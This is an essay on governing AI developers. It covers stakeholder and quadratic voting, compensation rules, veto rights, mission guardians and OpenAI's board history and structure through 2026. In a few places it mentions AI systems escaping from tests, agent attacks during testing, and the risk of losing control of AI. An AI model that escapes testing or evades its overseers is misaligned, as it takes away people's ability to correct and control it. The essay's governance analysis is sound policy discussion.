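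Votes with many voters are too slow for emergencies, such as a model escaping from a test, when somebody must decide within hours whether to shut it down. A large electorate could approve the shutdown policy beforehand. It could also decide whether the company should build a certain kind of system at all, since that decision can usually wait a few months.

Organised groups can capture a vote when most people don't take part. A company could mobilise its customers to demand an early release, and a rival could pay for a campaign to delay it. Crès and Tvede interpret lobbying as a way for shareholders to regain voting weight that stakeholder voting takes from them. In their model, lobbying can reduce excessive regulation, but it also restores the influence of money in a system meant to count people equally.

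The dispute about accountability has mostly concerned managers' discretion. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, criticise the idea that corporate leaders should weigh the interests of everyone they affect. They examined leaders' incentives and whether leaders had used their discretion to protect stakeholders, and concluded that the approach is inadequate and substantially counterproductive. A chief executive who answers to everybody can defend almost any decision by naming a group that benefits. Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that promises of good behaviour would weaken support for laws that protect stakeholders directly.

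Wachtell Lipton, a law firm, defended stakeholder governance in *Professor Bebchuk’s Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020) and again urged companies to abandon shareholder primacy. But neither side's main argument settles whether outsiders should vote. Bebchuk and Tallarita's criticism is much stronger against a mission statement that promises to consider the public, which managers can ignore, than against a real transfer of votes, which would let the public remove directors.

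The usual argument for giving votes to shareholders also supports giving them to outsiders whom a risky AI project could harm. Hart and Zingales explain that workers, customers and lenders have contracts or can leave, while shareholders have little protection except their votes. A bystander whose bank loses its records to a runaway AI model has no contract with the developer and no way to leave. Hart and Zingales accept that a company's founders may give votes to groups that contracts protect poorly, although they think most companies should give votes to shareholders.

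### Ways to widen the vote

Most attempts to widen company votes try to give ordinary investors more control over shares they already own. By 2017, institutions held about 60% of US public equity and households 27%, so fund managers cast most of the votes. Under pass-through voting, fund managers let their investors choose how to use those votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have introduced such programmes since 2021. Investors usually pick a ready-made policy, such as one based on environmental goals or a religious faith, and the manager votes their shares accordingly.

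*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) reports that only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. The policies also bundle many issues, so an investor who wants strict AI safety rules may have to accept a position on executive pay as well. Hart and Zingales suggest that funds could instead advertise a precise rule. One fund might support emissions cuts that cost up to $100 a ton, and another up to $200. A fund could similarly promise to vote for delaying a risky model whenever the delay would cost shareholders less than a stated amount.

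Investor assemblies would replace millions of uninformed votes with a small number of informed ones. About 150 randomly chosen investors would hear from experts, discuss the moral trade-offs and write guidelines for fund managers. Governments have used similar citizens' assemblies on abortion, electoral reform and climate policy. A group of 150 is large enough to reflect clear majorities. If 60% of investors hold a view, most members of a truly random assembly will hold it too about 99% of the time. But people can decline the invitation, and those who accept may differ from those who don't. Fulay and colleagues also warn that powerful companies could capture an assembly.

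Their own proposal is to give each investor an AI representative. A language model would learn the investor's views from questionnaires, interviews and earlier votes, then estimate how likely the investor is to support each new proposal. The fund would weight these probabilities by the size of each investment and add them up. Developers could test the system by comparing its predictions with real votes. Eventually it might predict how people would vote if they had time to study the question.

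Small choices in such a system could change the result. Suppose three investors with equal stakes are 60%, 60% and 10% likely to support a proposal. If the fund rounds each probability to a yes or a no, the proposal wins by two votes to one. If it averages them, support is 43% and the proposal loses. The fund would have to choose between these methods in advance.

Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that the models may represent some groups less accurately than others, and that investors may stop paying attention once a machine votes for them. They also describe AI representatives as incorruptible, which is too generous when the vote concerns AI. A developer whose model voted on its own release would have a conflict of interest, and an investor could hardly tell whether the model had skewed a prediction.

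Pass-through voting and these AI representatives keep the rule of one share, one vote. In the system Fulay and colleagues describe, a person with $1 million in a fund outweighs 99 people with $10,000 each, and someone with no investments has no representative. A citizens' assembly that included people without shares would come closer to stakeholder voting. Public regulation also comes closer, and Crès and Tvede treat it as a rough substitute for stakeholder voting, since voters elect the governments that regulate companies.

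Bachmann and colleagues propose making collective decisions throughout the development of a model. People could vote on whether to allow a particular use of AI, which data to train on, what the training should reward, which values to teach and whether the finished system is ready. These decisions need different methods. Choosing five safety measures from a list of fifty resembles electing a committee, so the voting rule should take minorities' concerns into account. When people vote on a numerical pass mark, using the median of their answers limits the influence of extreme demands. The researchers know of no established method for choosing the measures and the pass marks together.

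The paper presents the framework as a plan for research and doesn't test it on a real developer. The framework does offer a way to check whether participation has any effect, which is to compare a system's output with and without the public's input and ask the people consulted whether they prefer the version that used it. Equal treatment alone is a poor test, because a company that ignores everyone also treats them equally.

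Bachmann and colleagues allow unequal weights. People who face more of the harm may deserve more influence, and the right weights may differ between stages. For example, patients might have more say over a medical system's safety limits than over its architecture. A deliberative council advised by experts could set these weights, but a company's founders or a legislature would probably have to choose the council before anyone else had a vote.

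## Letting strength of preference count

Suppose three people vote on whether a company should release a model. Elsa and Hugo would each gain $1 million from the release, and Vera would lose $10 million. The release passes by two votes to one and leaves the group $8 million worse off. Vera's ballot would have looked the same if she had stood to lose only $10.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. Under unanimity Vera could block the release, but she could also block it over a loss of $10. To tell the two cases apart, a decision rule needs some measure of what each person has at stake.

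Ignoring stakes leads to worse decisions in large electorates too. Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, consider voters who are equally likely to favour either option and whose stakes follow a bell curve. In a large electorate, majority voting achieves only about 80% of the benefit that the best choices would bring. It picks the worse option when the median voter is on one side and the average stake is on the other, as with Elsa, Hugo and Vera.

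### Paying the losers

Vera could pay Elsa and Hugo $2 million each to vote against the release. They would each get $2 million instead of $1 million, and she would lose $4 million instead of $10 million. But she needs only one of their votes, so she might pay Elsa alone and leave Hugo with nothing. Bargaining also gets harder as the group grows. If Vera's loss fell on 10,000 people at $1,000 each, each would be tempted to let the others pay.

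Economists have used such payments to work out what a company should do when its owners disagree. Nadia and Paul, whose shadow prices differ, can't agree on whether to release a model now or after outside tests. If releasing now would pay $150 a share in a boom, it is worth $11 a share more to Nadia than waiting for the tests, and $2 a share less to Paul. If each owns half of the company, Nadia can pay Paul $5 for each share he holds, and both then prefer to release now.

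Jacques Drèze turned this into a rule in 1974. Let θ be the fraction of the company that an owner holds, and λ that owner's shadow price for income in a particular state. The company's price for income in that state is the sum of θ × λ over all the owners, and the company chooses the plan that is worth most at these prices. If it chose a less valuable plan, the owners who would gain from switching could pay those who would lose enough to leave everyone better off.

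Drèze's rule uses the shares that people hold after trading. In 1979, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed using the shares that people held before trading. Suppose that Paul started with nine tenths of the company and sold shares to Nadia until each had half, and that their shadow prices are the same as before.

| Rule | Weight on Nadia | Weight on Paul | Value per share of releasing now instead of waiting |
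|---|---|---|---|
| Drèze | 1/2 | 1/2 | +$4.50 |
| Grossman and Hart | 1/10 | 9/10 | −$0.70 |

The company would release now under Drèze's rule and wait under Grossman and Hart's. At a company about to sell shares to the public, Grossman and Hart's rule would count the preferences of the founders and early investors, while Drèze's would count those of whoever owns the shares after the sale.

Drèze's version assumes that owners choose the plan once trading is over, so they needn't predict how it will affect the share price. In Grossman and Hart's version, owners choose before they trade, and anyone who intends to sell cares about the price. Grossman and Hart assume that each owner expects the market to value future profits exactly as that owner does. Drèze, Lachiri and Minelli (2007), in *Shareholder-efficient production plans in a multi-period economy*, reject this assumption. A dying shareholder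 with no heirs may place no value on profits ten years away, but would be foolish to expect the same of buyers. In their version, the original owners decide, and each uses a separate forecast of what the market will pay. They leave out later owners' preferences because, over many periods, the company would need to know the preferences of everyone who will ever hold its shares.

Neither rule requires anyone to pay, so the company could release now and leave Paul $2 a share worse off. Dierker, Dierker and Grodal (1999) stress in *Incomplete Markets and the Firm* that the payments are only hypothetical, and they construct an example in which a plan that satisfies Drèze's rule gives shareholders the lowest total benefit of any available plan. This can happen because the rule holds everyone's shares fixed when it compares plans. The three economists liken this to a town choosing between motorways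 to two different cities. A resident who would use one road twice as often as a neighbour may hardly use the other, so use of one road is a poor guide to the value of the other.

### When payments and votes agree

Payments favour the plan with the highest total value, while a vote favours the plan with enough supporters. Crès and Tvede's *Proxy fights in incomplete markets* (2001) describes a setting where both lead to the same plans. Their later paper, *The Drèze and Grossman-Hart criteria for production in incomplete markets*, gives conditions under which a plan chosen through payments also survives a vote at the lowest supermajority that guarantees a stable outcome.

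In Crès and Tvede's 2009 model, Drèze's plan survives a vote at a threshold below 64% if owners' incomes and tastes are smoothly spread. The proof also assumes that an extra dollar today is worth the same to every owner, and that owners' shadow prices and shareholdings vary linearly with their incomes and tastes.

The gains and losses of Elsa, Hugo and Vera don't form a smooth spread. Their median is a gain of $1 million, but their average is a loss of about $2.7 million, so a vote would approve the release and payments would stop it.

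### Buying votes at a rising price

Under quadratic voting, people can buy as many votes as they like, but v votes cost v² units of money. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Glen Weyl proposed the rule in 2012, and Goeree and Zhang arrived at it independently.

The square makes people buy votes in proportion to their stakes. Suppose a voter gains u if their side wins, and each vote they buy raises the chance of that by a small amount k. Then v votes are worth k × u × v to them. If the price is c × v², an additional vote costs about 2cv. The voter keeps buying until the cost of another vote equals its value, which gives

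2cv = ku, or v = ku/(2c).

If k is the same for everyone, a person with ten times the stake buys ten times as many votes, and the side with more at stake wins. Other pricing rules don't have this property. If every vote cost the same, people with small stakes would buy none and the person with the largest stake could buy the result. If v votes cost v³, someone with ten times the stake would buy only about three times as many.

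Suppose v votes cost $25,000 × v², and each of the three voters thinks each vote they buy raises their chance of winning by five percentage points. Elsa and Hugo buy one vote each for $25,000, Vera buys ten for $2.5 million, and the release fails by ten votes to two. Goeree and Zhang would then give each person a rebate equal to the average of what the other two paid. After the rebates, Elsa and Hugo are each about $1.24 million ahead and Vera is about $2.48 million behind, so all three do better than if the release had gone ahead.

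A group of three is too small for this argument. If Vera knew what the others would do, she would buy three votes instead of ten. Lalley and Weyl show in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) that k isn't the same for everyone in equilibrium even in a large electorate, but they prove that the lost benefit becomes negligible as the electorate grows.

Goeree and Zhang tested quadratic voting on 250 people in Zürich. In each round, a participant had a three-in-four chance of a 10-point stake and a one-in-four chance of a 70-point stake. Majority voting lost 22% of the possible benefit in groups of three and 28% in groups of eleven, while quadratic voting lost 7% and 13%. People with small stakes bought too many votes, perhaps because they overestimated their chance of changing the result. After trying both rules, 18 of the 20 larger groups chose quadratic voting for the remaining rounds.

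Evidence from real political questions is weaker. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) surveyed 647 Californians on four proposed ballot measures. About half used a simplified form of quadratic voting without money, in which they could cast one ordinary vote on each measure or fewer, heavier votes on the measures they cared about most. All four results were the same as under majority voting. The study then simulated similar electorates by redrawing the sample 10,000 times. A minority won at least one measure in about 30% of these simulations, and the average share of the possible benefit rose from 94% to 98%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In 31% of the simulations where a minority won, the result was worse overall than under majority voting.

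People also need to understand the rule. RadicalxChange, the campaign group behind a trial on local spending in Harlem, warned afterwards in *Quadratic Voting in New York City* that a new voting method may give unrepresentative results until the whole public understands it.

### Charging people for the losses they cause

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed another method between 1961 and 1973. Each person states what the project is worth to them, and the project goes ahead if the total is positive. Anyone whose statement changes the result pays what the change costs everyone else.

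Elsa and Hugo report gains of $1 million each and Vera reports a loss of $10 million, so the release doesn't go ahead. Without Vera, it would have gone ahead and the others would have gained $2 million, so she pays $2 million. Elsa and Hugo pay nothing because neither changed the result. Vera can't do better by lying. If she exaggerated her loss, she would pay the same. If she reported a loss of less than $2 million, the release would go ahead and she would lose $10 million to save $2 million. If Elsa alone claimed a gain of $20 million, the release would go ahead, but she would have to pay $9 million for a benefit of $1 million.

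Vera's $2 million has to leave the group, because Elsa and Hugo would have a reason to overstate their gains if they received it. If each claimed $4 million, Vera would owe $8 million and the decision would stay the same. Elsa and Hugo therefore get no compensation for losing the release they wanted.

Kenneth Arrow and, independently, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet solved the budget problem in 1979 with rebates that depend only on other people's payments. But the charges in their method depend in a complicated way on how likely different stakes are, and people do best by reporting honestly only if others do too. Goeree and Zhang show that in a large electorate these charges become proportional to the square of each person's bid, so their version of quadratic voting is a simple approximation to this method.

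### When the loss is a catastrophe

All three methods depend on what people can pay. If Vera had only $75,000, she could buy 1.7 votes at the price in the example and would lose to Elsa and Hugo's combined two votes. She also couldn't pay the $2 million charge or offer Elsa enough to change sides. A poor person facing death may therefore have less influence than a rich person hoping for a modest profit.

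People may also lie about their stakes. Under Drèze's rule, an owner who reports inflated shadow prices gains influence over the plan. Drèze and colleagues don't solve this problem, though they note that lying has a drawback for the owner, because the company then invests as if the owner cared more about the future than they do. And if outsiders pay a developer to cancel a risky release, other developers have a reason to announce risky releases of their own.

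The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method removes the incentive for one person to lie, but not for two people to lie together. Suppose Elsa and Hugo each falsely claim a gain of $20 million from the release. It goes ahead, and either claim alone would have been enough, so neither person has changed the result. They therefore pay nothing, and Vera loses $10 million.

Quadratic voting lets people gain votes by using several names. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) considers online organisations in which people vote with digital tokens and each account's votes equal the square root of its tokens. Someone with 100 tokens gets ten votes from one account but 100 votes by spreading them over 100 accounts. A company using quadratic voting would have to verify voters' identities and look for people voting on others' behalf. Bribery is a danger even when all identities are genuine. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025)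 proves that quadratic voting can help a briber, since it gives small holders more weight and may not make their votes more expensive to buy.

Quadratic voting also treats confidence as strength of preference. Suppose six directors put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the seventh puts it at 20%, and all of them think a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as a successful release would be good. The expected value of the release is then 0.9 times the gain from success for each of the six, and −19 times that gain for the seventh. Under ordinary voting, the board releases the model by six votes to one. Under quadratic voting, the seventh director buys more than three times as many votes as the other six together and stops the release. The directors would reach the same decision by taking the linear average of their risk estimates.

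If people want the same thing and differ only in what they know, the rising price of each extra vote under quadratic voting can do harm. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes research by Benhaim and colleagues in which this pricing can lead better-informed voters to abstain. A board would do better to share evidence about the risk first, and use quadratic voting only for any disagreement that remains.

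Money can compensate people for a small risk of death if they receive it beforehand. Someone might accept an additional risk of 1 in 10,000 for $1,000. That is $10 million per death, but few people would agree to certain death for $10 million. Payment afterwards can help the victims' families but not the victims. Owners' shadow prices for income after extinction are all zero, so Drèze's rule and Grossman and Hart's rule both ignore that state. People who aren't yet born can't make an offer, report a loss or buy a vote, although extinction would prevent all of them from living.

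### Credits, representatives and vetoes

A company could give everyone the same number of voting credits instead of letting them buy votes with money. This removes the advantage of wealth, but the credits need to cover several decisions. In a vote on a single question, everyone would spend all their credits, and the result would be the same as under majority rule.

Equal credits also limit how strongly anyone can object. Suppose Elsa, Hugo and Vera each have 100 credits for four decisions, one of which is the release. If Elsa and Hugo spend 25 credits on each decision, they each get five votes on the release. If Vera spends all 100 on the release, she gets ten votes and can only tie with them. With m decisions, a person who spends everything on one of them has √m times as many votes on it as someone who spreads their credits evenly. Over four decisions, that is twice as many, whether the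 person stands to lose ten times as much as others or a million times as much. Equal credits can therefore protect a minority with a fairly strong objection, but they don't give people enough extra votes to reflect the size of a catastrophe.

Representatives could hold credits for people who can't take part, such as future generations. Someone would have to decide how many credits each representative gets, and almost any number is defensible when there could be billions of future people. Representatives also wouldn't bear the losses they report or pay for votes with their own money, so they would lack the incentives that make the other methods accurate. A company could instead judge representatives by the reasons they give and replace those who neglect their duties.

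With a veto, nobody has to put a price on the loss. In a model that Drèze published in 1985, a company can adopt a plan only with the support of a majority of shares and of every director. Because each director can block a change, the model also avoids majority cycles. Tvede and Crès consider the need for unanimity among directors a drawback. But if one director represented the people a release could kill, no amount of money or votes on the other side could override that director's objection.

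A veto can give too much weight to a small loss, which is the opposite fault to majority voting. If Vera stood to lose only $10, she could use a veto to demand nearly $2 million from Elsa and Hugo. A charter could prevent this by forbidding payment for waiving the veto and limiting its use to risks of death above a stated level, though somebody would still have to estimate the risk. The charter would also need to deal with deaths caused by delay, since people who would die waiting for a cure have as good a claim to a representative as people the model might kill.

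## Giving a board power to override investors

Giving a veto to a director who represents the people a release could kill does little good if investors can replace that director. Shareholders elect the board in an ordinary company, so a director who keeps blocking profitable releases can expect to lose the seat. A few companies have tried to prevent this with mission guardians, directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who are allowed to put the company's mission above profit.

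In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) identify three beliefs behind giving a board power to override investors. The first is that a company should serve society at large, as well as its investors, staff and suppliers. The second is that directors who owe their seats to investors won't reliably do that. The third is that guardians who answer only to themselves can do it, if they have the power to overrule investors.

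The belief that guardians can speak for society needs the most defence. Under stakeholder voting, people whom a release might harm could vote out a director who ignored them, but they can't vote out guardians, who usually choose their own successors. A company also can't easily reward guardians for good work, because nobody can measure the benefit to humanity the way they measure profit.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with outside investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mission bodies also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but those companies have no outside investors. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, but both bodies want dividends to fund their causes, so their interests mostly match those of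 other shareholders.

### How OpenAI's board removed its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. Donations didn't cover its plans, so in 2019 the board moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. The subsidiary capped investors' profits at a multiple of their investment, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors fully controlled the subsidiary and apparently had no duty except to the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". By 2023 Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary but had no seat on the board.

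On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman chaired the board and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. At noon Altman joined a video call with all the other members except Brockman and learned that he was losing his job and his board seat. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned the same day.

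Four of the six directors, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, removed Altman. If the decision needed a majority of all the directors, all four had to agree. Altman and Brockman could have blocked it together if it had needed five votes.

Microsoft learned of Altman's removal moments before it happened. It publicly backed OpenAI's new leadership but privately pressed for his return, which other investors and OpenAI's senior managers also wanted. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On 19 November the four remaining directors told staff that they stood by the decision, and named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

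Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. (*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) puts the number at nearly 670 out of 700.) The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier, and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the removal.

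On 22 November the board gave way, and Altman returned as chief executive. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, the chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. The staff letter had asked for Taylor by name. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### When the people who must carry out a decision can leave

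Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors who had removed Altman were a majority of the four remaining board members. Their decision failed because it depended on several hundred employees staying, and nearly all of them could take jobs elsewhere.

The theorems about stable outcomes apply only to people who have votes. A higher voting threshold would not have made the decision hold, because the staff could have walked out even after a unanimous vote.

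A board can allow for this by judging each option by its outcome after everyone has reacted. Suppose the seven directors with the finished model think holding it is worth 10 if the staff stay, and releasing it is worth 4. If the staff leave and build the same model elsewhere, holding is worth nothing. If the probability of a walkout is q, holding is worth 10 × (1 − q) on average, which is more than 4 only if q is below 60%. Directors who all want to hold the model could therefore have good reason to release it. But this gives the staff a veto that is not in the charter, and a reason to exaggerate how willing they are to leave.

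The OpenAI employees' threat to leave was believable because, according to their letter, Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Each signature also made staying riskier. Even an employee who agreed with the board had little to gain from staying at an almost empty company, so the letter doesn't prove that nine tenths of the staff thought the board was wrong.

Staff can check a reckless or incompetent board by leaving. But many employees of AI companies own shares, so they are more likely to leave over a decision that lowers the company's value than over one that makes its models less safe. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Fried and Reiter cite, calls such employees "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about the company's social mission.

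Employees who worry about safety usually have less leverage. In October 2026 OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. A week later they wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they had acted within the company's working norms and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Concern about the speed of AI development is fairly common at OpenAI, where 394 employees signed the July petition to pace it. But a petition does a company no harm until people are ready to resign over it, and a company can replace three specialists much more easily than 700 people.

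A board that expects resistance could prepare by finding a successor the staff will accept and explaining its reasons to the partners it depends on. It could also take a smaller step, such as delaying one model instead of dismissing a popular chief executive. A delay gives staff less reason to leave, particularly if the warning came from them, as it did when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

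### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have turned the nonprofit into a large shareholder without control. It needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it mainly operates. They insisted that the nonprofit stay in charge. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's office said it had secured concessions to protect charitable assets and put safety first, along with a promise that OpenAI would stay in California.

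On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The Foundation then owned 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and current and former employees 47%.

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Appoint every director of the company | The Foundation |
| Remove directors | The Foundation; or holders of two thirds of the other shares, for up to a third of the board in any 12 months |
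| Veto a change of mission or certain major sales and mergers | The Foundation |
| Halt a release on safety grounds | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

Investors have limited power to remove directors. If each share carries one vote, Microsoft had about 36% of the votes outside the Foundation in October 2025, enough to prevent the other investors from reaching the two thirds needed to remove a director. Even if investors did remove one, the Foundation could choose the replacement. Selling shares to the public wouldn't end the Foundation's control, because under the charter it keeps a majority of the votes in board elections as long as it holds a single share of a special class.

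On most matters, the directors must balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Suppose a plan scores +10 for investors, −3 for affected people and −4 for the mission. With equal weights, the average is +1 and the directors approve the plan. If they give investors a weight of 20% and the other two 40% each, the average is −0.8 and they reject it. A court would probably uphold either decision, provided the directors were well informed and had no personal stake in it.

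On safety and security questions, the charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not profit. Whether an issue counts as a safety question can therefore determine the result. In the example, the plan would fail because only the −4 would count. Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to raise safety issues, which would give directors wide freedom to ignore investors. But serving the mission doesn't always require caution. A director who thinks a model will speed up cures could vote to release it for humanity's benefit, without considering profit.

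The Safety and Security Committee can order precautions and halt a model's release, even when the model meets the company's own risk limits. A release therefore goes ahead unless the committee halts it. If halting a release takes a majority of the committee, a tied vote would let it proceed. The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who doesn't sit on the company's board.

The published terms also refer specifically to stopping releases, but the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before any release. The committee oversees safety during development and might be able to order a stop then, though its full powers aren't public.

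### What had changed by December 2026

The two boards still share most of their members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, reports that only two of the 11 Foundation directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, don't also sit on the company's board. Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding another such director. When the whole Foundation board votes, the nine directors who sit on both boards can outvote the two who don't. Independence therefore matters most on the safety committee, where Christiano also serves.

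In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that Christiano can also attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. This access should make it harder for managers to withhold information from the committee, which was one of the complaints about Altman in 2023.

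Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought a lawsuit that might have clarified how far a nonprofit's directors may go in turning it into a business. He sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had brought the claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose too late, and the judge adopted its verdict two days later. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis, the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose. In August, the claims about competition were still pending, the parties were in mediation, and Musk had not yet filed an appeal.

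California itself sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the suit names both the Foundation and the company. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem, and that OpenAI had investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

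The suit is some evidence against Tallarita's argument that state attorneys general are too busy and short-staffed to police a nonprofit's mission. But the reported claims rest on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. California could bring such claims against an AI developer with no guardians, and it brought these only after the attack.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and expects to list in 2027, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. In a memo on 3 December, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told staff to make revenue the company's "north star" while resisting pressures that get in the way of the mission. Annualised revenue had reportedly been flat since September at about $50 billion, about 20% below the company's target. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell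 a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a good price.

### Whether guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can do too much, and may then harm investors and defeat their own mission at the same time. They call this "double trouble", and their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Critics usually expect the opposite problem, that guardians will give in to investors.

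When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that nine of the ice cream company's 11 directors would be independent, choose their own successors and protect the company's social mission and brand. In July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the business that made its ice cream in Israel, because it wanted to end sales in the West Bank. Politicians attacked the decision, and at least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli business permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, including the West Bank, where the directors had wanted sales to end.

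Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, Altman kept his job, and most of the directors lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati, who had reputations for caution, later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

Two companies are very little evidence about how often this happens. If only 30% of such arrangements failed, there would still be a 9% chance that both failed. Ben & Jerry's board also worked for about 20 years without an open break with Unilever. By its own account, it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. Guardians' successes are easy to miss because plans that an owner quietly drops don't make the news. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the small sample and say that guardians may work well elsewhere. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes they discuss.

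The Ben & Jerry's dispute is a poor model for a decision about a dangerous AI system. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside the company's historical mission. If so, the case is better evidence that guardians can stray from their purpose than of what happens when they pursue it. Ben & Jerry's directors also had limited powers, and Unilever defeated them through its control of the business, whereas OpenAI's directors controlled the whole company and lost to its staff. A clearer contract might have prevented the Ben & Jerry's dispute, but it wouldn't have kept OpenAI's employees from leaving.

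The harm to investors is also uncertain. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a short period in 2021, but it had published disappointing results at about the same time. OpenAI's investors came close to heavy losses, but the company recovered within a week and kept growing for years.

The effect on OpenAI's mission is even harder to judge, because people disagree about why the board acted. In its statement, the board cited Altman's lack of candour. News reports described fears that he was releasing products too quickly, and a quarrel between him and Toner over a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had other reasons, and perhaps simply disliked Altman. If the main problem was that he had misled the board, directors chosen by investors might have faced the same decision, so the removal, although it backfired,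 would be weaker evidence against guardians in particular. The cautious researchers might have left anyway, and nobody knows whether their work elsewhere has made AI more or less safe overall.

### Whether guardians do too little

Tallarita made the opposite criticism after Altman's return, arguing that even creative governance structures would struggle to tame the profit motive because AI development requires such large investments. The *Harvard Law Review* note concludes that "amoral drift", a gradual shift from social goals towards profit, may be inevitable at AI companies. Guardians may keep their legal powers but never use them, because investors can refuse the next round of funding, partners can withhold computing power, and founders and employees can leave.

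Parts of OpenAI's recent record fit this account. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The overlap between the two boards and the new emphasis on revenue also fit the account. However, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, when it badly needed revenue. It is unclear how much the guardians contributed to that decision, because the company's researchers had raised the alarm.

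The two criticisms are compatible. Removing a chief executive is so disruptive that guardians may tolerate many small problems before they try it, and then act too late and too drastically. A committee that can delay one model could use that power more often and with less disruption. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's present directors are unlikely to repeat the events of 2023 soon and may well be tempted to put profit first. They expect the danger of directors doing too much to grow over the decades, as new directors face conflicts that nobody foresaw in 2025.

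If investors can dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's failsafe allows, the guardians are less likely to overreact but more likely to do too little. If wrongly releasing a model would do far more harm than wrongly holding it back, a company should be more willing to accept guardians who sometimes overreact.

### A safety committee at every AI company

Few companies seem likely to appoint guardians voluntarily. According to Gioino, neither Sutskever nor Murati adopted such a structure for the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require one part of it, a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. A general rule would also keep investors from favouring startups without a committee.

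The committee's effect would depend heavily on who appointed its members. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually take board seats in the startups they fund and often control the board. A committee drawn from those directors would have the same reasons as the full board to favour an early release. The law would need to reserve places for people whom investors can't remove, and to specify whether a model may go ahead when the committee is divided. It would also have to cover established companies, since Google and Meta develop advanced models too.

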